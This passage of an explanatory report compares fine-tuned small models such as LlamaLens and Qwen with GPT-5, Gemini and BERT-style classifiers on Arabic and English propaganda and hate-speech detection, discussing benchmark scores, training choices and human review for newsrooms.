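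A cleaner test would have each model choose the allowed label to which it gives the highest probability, so that neither could refuse or misspell an answer. Another option is to test a version trained on only a few hundred examples, because models tend to learn the format early in training and the task itself more slowly, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains.

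### Missing comparisons

The team did not train a version on one language alone, so it is unclear whether the Arabic data helped with Hindi, or whether three single-language models would have done better. The final Hindi scores are well above the base model's, but LlamaLens was also trained on Hindi data, so the improvement is not evidence that training on the other languages helped.

They also did not train models on single tasks. Such models would show whether learning 18 tasks together helps or whether the tasks interfere with each other, as the SemEval result hints. They could also help show how much of the improvement comes from learning the output format. *How2Everything* (2026), which deals with step-by-step instructions, ran a similar test by training a model on a restricted set of topics, reasoning that gains from format alone should spread to all the others. If a version of LlamaLens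 trained only on news topics also got much better at labeling hate speech, the most likely reason would be that it had learned to return a bare label.

Finally, the team did not test whether training weakened general abilities such as answering questions, reasoning or following unfamiliar instructions. These losses can be large. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), training a model that handles images and text on a counting task lowered its average on unrelated tasks from 0.76 to 0.63, although training on another task brought it back to 0.74. Gan and colleagues found a steeper drop on grade-school math, where a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 78.0% to 19.5% after LoRA training. The trained model answered briefly even when it had room to reason, while the original worked through the problem. The instruction in every LlamaLens classification example is likewise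 to return a label "without any explanation", so a journalist who wants to know why the model flagged a post may get a worse answer from LlamaLens than from the model it was built on.

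## How small trained models compare with larger general models

The LlamaLens experiments did not compare the model with large general models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, a comparison that a newsroom choosing a tool would want. No one outside QCRI appears to have published a test of LlamaLens either. The closest substitute is evidence on similar small models, though most of it also comes from Alam's group.

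Before LlamaLens, the group had found that older trained systems slightly outperformed GPT-4 in Arabic. *LAraBench* (Abdelali, Mubarak and colleagues, 2024) compared general models with the best earlier system for each dataset. Across 31 test setups, the earlier systems averaged 0.700 and GPT-4 averaged 0.641 zero-shot. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's average to 0.675, closing more than half of the gap.

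These averages hide large differences between tasks. On ArSAS, a sentiment dataset, GPT-4 scored 0.598 even with examples, against 0.758 for the best earlier system. On ANS, a stance dataset, GPT-4 scored 0.762 without examples, close to the best earlier system's 0.767, but adding examples lowered its score to 0.721. LlamaLens later scored 0.926 on what appears to be the same dataset, so training seems to have helped a lot there. These comparisons use GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

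### PropXplain

In *PropXplain*, Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained LlamaLens's base model on a single task, deciding whether a passage was propagandistic and explaining why. OpenAI's o1 wrote the training explanations after seeing the correct labels. The scores below are macro F1.

| Model | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.567 | 0.630 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, untrained | 0.588 | 0.562 |
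| Llama 3.1-8B, trained to label and explain | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, trained only to label | 0.780 | 0.686 |
| AraBERT (Arabic) or BERT-base (English), trained | 0.749 | 0.691 |

Training helped far more than size did. GPT-4o, the larger model, did slightly worse than the untrained Llama model in Arabic and worse than the trained one in both languages. However, AraBERT and BERT-base did about as well as the trained Llama model with a small fraction of its parameters. For tasks that need only a yes-or-no label, these results support collecting labeled examples but give little reason to train an 8-billion-parameter model on them.

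The larger model can also explain its answers, which BERT-style classifiers cannot do. Training it to explain lowered its score by 0.020 in Arabic and 0.011 in English, a small loss for a journalist who needs to know why a passage was flagged. The quality of the explanations is less clear. Human raters gave o1's explanations between 4.3 and 4.8 out of 5, but Hasanain and colleagues judged the trained model's explanations only by their similarity to o1's.

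### ProBel

*ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger study by the same group, with newer general models. It keeps PropXplain's 21,097 Arabic passages and expands the English data from 250 articles to 347. The English part has between 25,000 and 27,000 sentences (two tables in the paper give different counts). The Arabic passages come from 300 news agencies and from tweets about the Israeli–Palestinian war, which is also a major topic of the English articles.

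Each passage has four kinds of annotation:

- **A yes-or-no label** for propaganda.
- **Techniques**, chosen from a list of 23. Examples are loaded language, name-calling, appeal to fear, straw man and whataboutism. The list is divided into six broader categories.
- **Spans**, the exact stretches of text that express each technique.
- **An explanation**, again by o1.

The yes-or-no label marks a passage as propagandistic if annotators found at least one span in it that uses a propaganda technique. This applies to 64% of the Arabic passages and 28% of the English ones.

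The team used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model from Alibaba, on both languages and on five tasks at once: the yes-or-no label, the broad categories, the techniques, and two formats for marking spans. The table gives macro F1 for the yes-or-no label. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned before answering.

| Model | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common label | 0.380 | 0.419 |
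| Gemini 3.1 Pro, zero-shot | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 0.646 | 0.657 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, zero-shot | 0.672 | 0.437 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | 0.439 | 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 0.763 | 0.735 |
| AraBERT or BERT-base, trained | 0.746 | 0.719 |

The trained Qwen model beat GPT-5 by 0.117 in Arabic and 0.078 in English. The small BERT-style models scored slightly lower than the Qwen model. Kmainasi and colleagues did not test LlamaLens. Its score of 0.747 on the Arabic propaganda dataset ArPro was calculated on a different test set with a different measure. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are no longer the newest models from OpenAI and Google.

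The zero-shot scores depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-5 and Gemini got one long prompt covering every task, while the open models got a separate prompt for each. When the team gave the untrained Qwen model the long prompt and let it reason, its Arabic score rose from 0.439 to 0.642, almost exactly GPT-5's, but its English score fell from 0.683 to 0.598. Gemini did better in Arabic without reasoning, at 0.553. The untrained Llama model scored 0.672 on the Arabic test set where PropXplain had measured 0.588.

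High scores on the test probably depend on something that neither model could work out from the instructions, since a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 is unlikely to really be as good as GPT-5 at understanding Arabic news.

Solved examples can supply some of this missing information. With three similar examples in the prompt, the untrained Qwen model reached 0.688 in Arabic, closing about three quarters of the gap between its original score and the trained model's. In English, three examples lowered its score to 0.655. The team did not give GPT-5 or Gemini any examples, so the study shows that training beats zero-shot prompting, but not that it beats the best use of a large general model.

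### Techniques and spans

The advantage of training was less consistent on the finer-grained tasks. For naming techniques in English, the trained Qwen model had a micro F1 of 0.272, slightly below GPT-5 without reasoning (0.276) and Gemini (0.284). In Arabic, it scored 0.575, well above GPT-5's 0.358. But always answering "loaded language" would have scored 0.466, which is also higher than GPT-5's score, and much of the trained model's score could come from learning which technique is most common. The trained model scored zero on 11 of the 14 rarest Arabic techniques and 10 of the 11 rarest English ones.

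For spans, a model gets partial credit for marking part of the right text, but only if it labels the technique correctly. If annotators marked a 20-character phrase as name-calling and the model marks only 10 of those characters with the same label, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. If it labels them whataboutism instead, its F1 is 0.

Even the trained model was poor at identifying which exact words are propaganda. Its best span scores were 0.411 in Arabic and 0.241 in English. GPT-5 and Gemini listed their spans instead of inserting tags into the text. In that format, the trained model scored 0.362 in Arabic, well above GPT-5's 0.218, and 0.241 in English, slightly above Gemini's 0.218.

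### Training on one language or both

ProBel includes the single-language comparison that was missing from the LlamaLens experiments. All the trained versions in the table learned the same five tasks.

| Training data | Arabic label | Arabic techniques | English label | English techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.439 | 0.238 | 0.683 | 0.125 |
| Arabic only | 0.767 | 0.560 | 0.607 | 0.272 |
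| English only | 0.400 | 0.047 | 0.712 | 0.268 |
| Both | 0.763 | 0.575 | 0.735 | 0.272 |

English-only training cut the model's Arabic technique score from 0.238 to 0.047. Arabic-only training lowered the English yes-or-no score but more than doubled the English technique score, perhaps because both languages use the same 23 techniques. Training on both languages avoided the drop in Arabic and did at least roughly as well as training on either one alone. This supports LlamaLens's multilingual design, at least for Arabic and English. The small gains over single-language training could be due to chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs for these comparisons.

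The mix of training tasks also mattered. A model trained only to mark propagandistic spans in Arabic text scored 0.485 on labeling whether an Arabic passage is propagandistic, even though any passage with a marked span is propagandistic by definition. The model trained on all five tasks scored 0.767.

### Imitating a larger model

Labeled data is expensive, so the team also tested whether a small model could learn from GPT-5's reasoning. They gave GPT-5 each training passage with its correct annotations, had it write out reasoning that led to them, and trained the Qwen model to imitate that reasoning. The resulting model scored 0.727 in Arabic and 0.668 in English, better than the untrained model in Arabic but below direct training in both languages. This was a generous test of whether GPT-5's reasoning could replace human labels, because GPT-5 was given those labels.

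In a second method, self-distillation, a model learns from a frozen copy of itself that can see the correct answer. Training pushes the model toward the copy's predictions for each token (a word or piece of a word). The published version limits the influence of each possible token by replacing the disagreement $\ell$ with $\min(\ell, \tau)$, where $\tau$ is a fixed limit. Above the limit, a change in $\ell$ no longer changes the result, so the model learns nothing from that token. Kmainasi and colleagues found that the largest disagreements were often on the label itself, the very thing the model needed to learn. They used a gentler limit instead:

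$$f_\tau(\ell) = \tau \log\left(1 + \frac{\ell}{\tau}\right)$$

This keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Self-distillation raised the English score of another model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.449 to 0.692, but averaged over all tasks, it fell far short of training directly on the annotations.

### Better judgment or one team's conventions?

Training may mostly teach a model how one team applies its labels. In ProBel, a single instance of loaded language makes a passage propagandistic, and loaded language appears in roughly 83% of the propagandistic Arabic test passages. Thousands of labeled examples can teach a model how emotive a word has to be to count as loaded, which the definitions in the untrained models' prompts could not.

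People also find this hard to judge. Agreement between individual annotators and the final labels was 0.546 for Arabic spans and 0.535 for English ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Experts resolved the disagreements, and a trained model scores higher when it reproduces their decisions. Agreement on the simpler yes-or-no label was probably higher, but the paper does not report it.

The best evidence for the objection comes from the team's experiment with expanded English data. The team trained Qwen on either the original or the expanded collection and tested each version on both the original PropXplain test set and the new one.

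| Training data | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original English, yes-or-no label only | 0.641 | 0.582 |
| Expanded English, yes-or-no label only | 0.593 | 0.711 |
| Expanded English plus Arabic, all tasks | 0.685 | 0.735 |

The model trained on the original data scored 0.582 on the new test set, below the untrained model's 0.683. Training on one collection had made it worse on another, even though both came from the same project and shared the same techniques and similar topics. An outside newsroom's articles would probably differ more. Adding Arabic and the other tasks to the training gave the best result on both test sets, so broader training may teach something more general, but both sets come from the same project.

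One reply is that a newsroom may want a model to apply the newsroom's own conventions. If its editors have agreed on what counts as a personal attack in reader comments, a model that applies their rule consistently is more useful than one that uses a different definition, however sophisticated. This is a good argument for training a model on the newsroom's own labeled posts, but a weaker one for using LlamaLens as released, because LlamaLens learned the conventions of 52 research datasets, which sometimes differ even within a task.

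None of these studies directly tested whether the trained model's lead reflects more than a match with the original annotators' habits. A direct test would collect passages on which it and GPT-5 disagree and ask new experts which answer is better, without telling them which model gave it. If the experts usually preferred the trained model's answers, those habits alone would not explain its lead.

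### Training a commercial model

A newsroom can use a small trained model, an untrained commercial model, or a commercial model it has trained itself, since OpenAI and Google let customers train some of their models. In *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2025) took the last approach for MAHED 2025, a competition on Arabic posts and memes, and came first overall.

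For emotion, offensive language and hate speech in text, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini for each task. The three models' combined macro F1 of 0.578 was the best in that part of the competition. They did not report the original model's scores on these tasks, so the result does not show how much the training helped.

In their meme results, training raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.611 to 0.765, although the two versions had different prompts. A trained Llama model with 11 billion parameters reached 0.736, so most of the gain was possible without a commercial model. On a task with three labels (hope, hate or neither), a support vector machine using text representations from Google scored 0.689, almost the same as trained GPT-4o-mini at 0.697.

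A newsroom that trains a commercial model doesn't need to run its own hardware, but it has to send its labeled posts to another company and depend on that company to keep the model available.

### An independent Arabic comparison

*Evaluating Jev on Arabic* (Elsafty, Deußer and colleagues, November 2026) provides independent scores on some of the same data. It reports zero-shot results for 67 systems on 43 tasks, but does not include LlamaLens. The researchers, from the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and the University of Bonn, mainly studied Jev, a "decision model" that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text.

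One group of six tasks covers news and claims, with 300 test items per task. It includes the Arabic propaganda data that LlamaLens also used and three datasets from competitions that Alam helped run. Jev 1.14.0 averaged 70.6 out of 100, and Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, averaged 68.6. Qwen3.8-27B, which is similar in size to Gemma-4-31B, averaged 53.9, below the 57.0 of Jais-2-8B, a much smaller model built for Arabic. Across all 43 tasks, however, Jais-2-8B averaged 54.5 and Gemma-4-31B averaged 71.8.

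The choice of general model therefore matters a great deal, and a newsroom could download a strong one and run it without training it. But it is hard to tell from these scores whether training would do better. On the news tasks, Elsafty and colleagues measured F1 for the positive class only, so their averages are not comparable with ProBel's macro F1. Positive-class F1 can also be high for a poor classifier. If 64% of passages are propagandistic, as in ProBel's Arabic data, a program that labels every passage propaganda scores 0.78.

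### Human review

Kmainasi and colleagues advise using propaganda detectors to support trained human reviewers, especially in high-stakes moderation and policy decisions. They warn that these detectors can mislabel content and that people could use them to suppress legitimate criticism, satire or political expression. They also ask users to report results separately for each language and task, since an average can hide a serious weakness in one.

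*AHA-MEMES* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026), a related study of hateful Arabic memes, reports that a trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had a macro F1 of 0.768, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.711 and GPT-5 at 0.628. Readers can use the published accuracy and recall to work out how many of the 1,000 test memes each model got wrong.

| Model | Hateful memes found | Hateful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
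|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 221 | 116 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 154 | 183 | 43 |
| GPT-5, zero-shot | 95 | 242 | 17 |

The trained model found more than twice as many hateful memes as GPT-5, but it also wrongly flagged five times as many non-hateful ones, a category that includes offensive memes that do not attack a protected group. A newsroom mainly worried about suppressing satire might reasonably prefer GPT-5 despite its lower score. Gemini's errors show how hard it is to distinguish hate from humor. It sometimes mistook sectarian or misogynistic attacks for humor, and it flagged crude jokes in dialect that the annotators had judged not hateful.

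Human reviewers can catch wrongly flagged memes before anyone removes them, but they can catch the ones the model missed only if they also check a sample of the memes it didn't flag.
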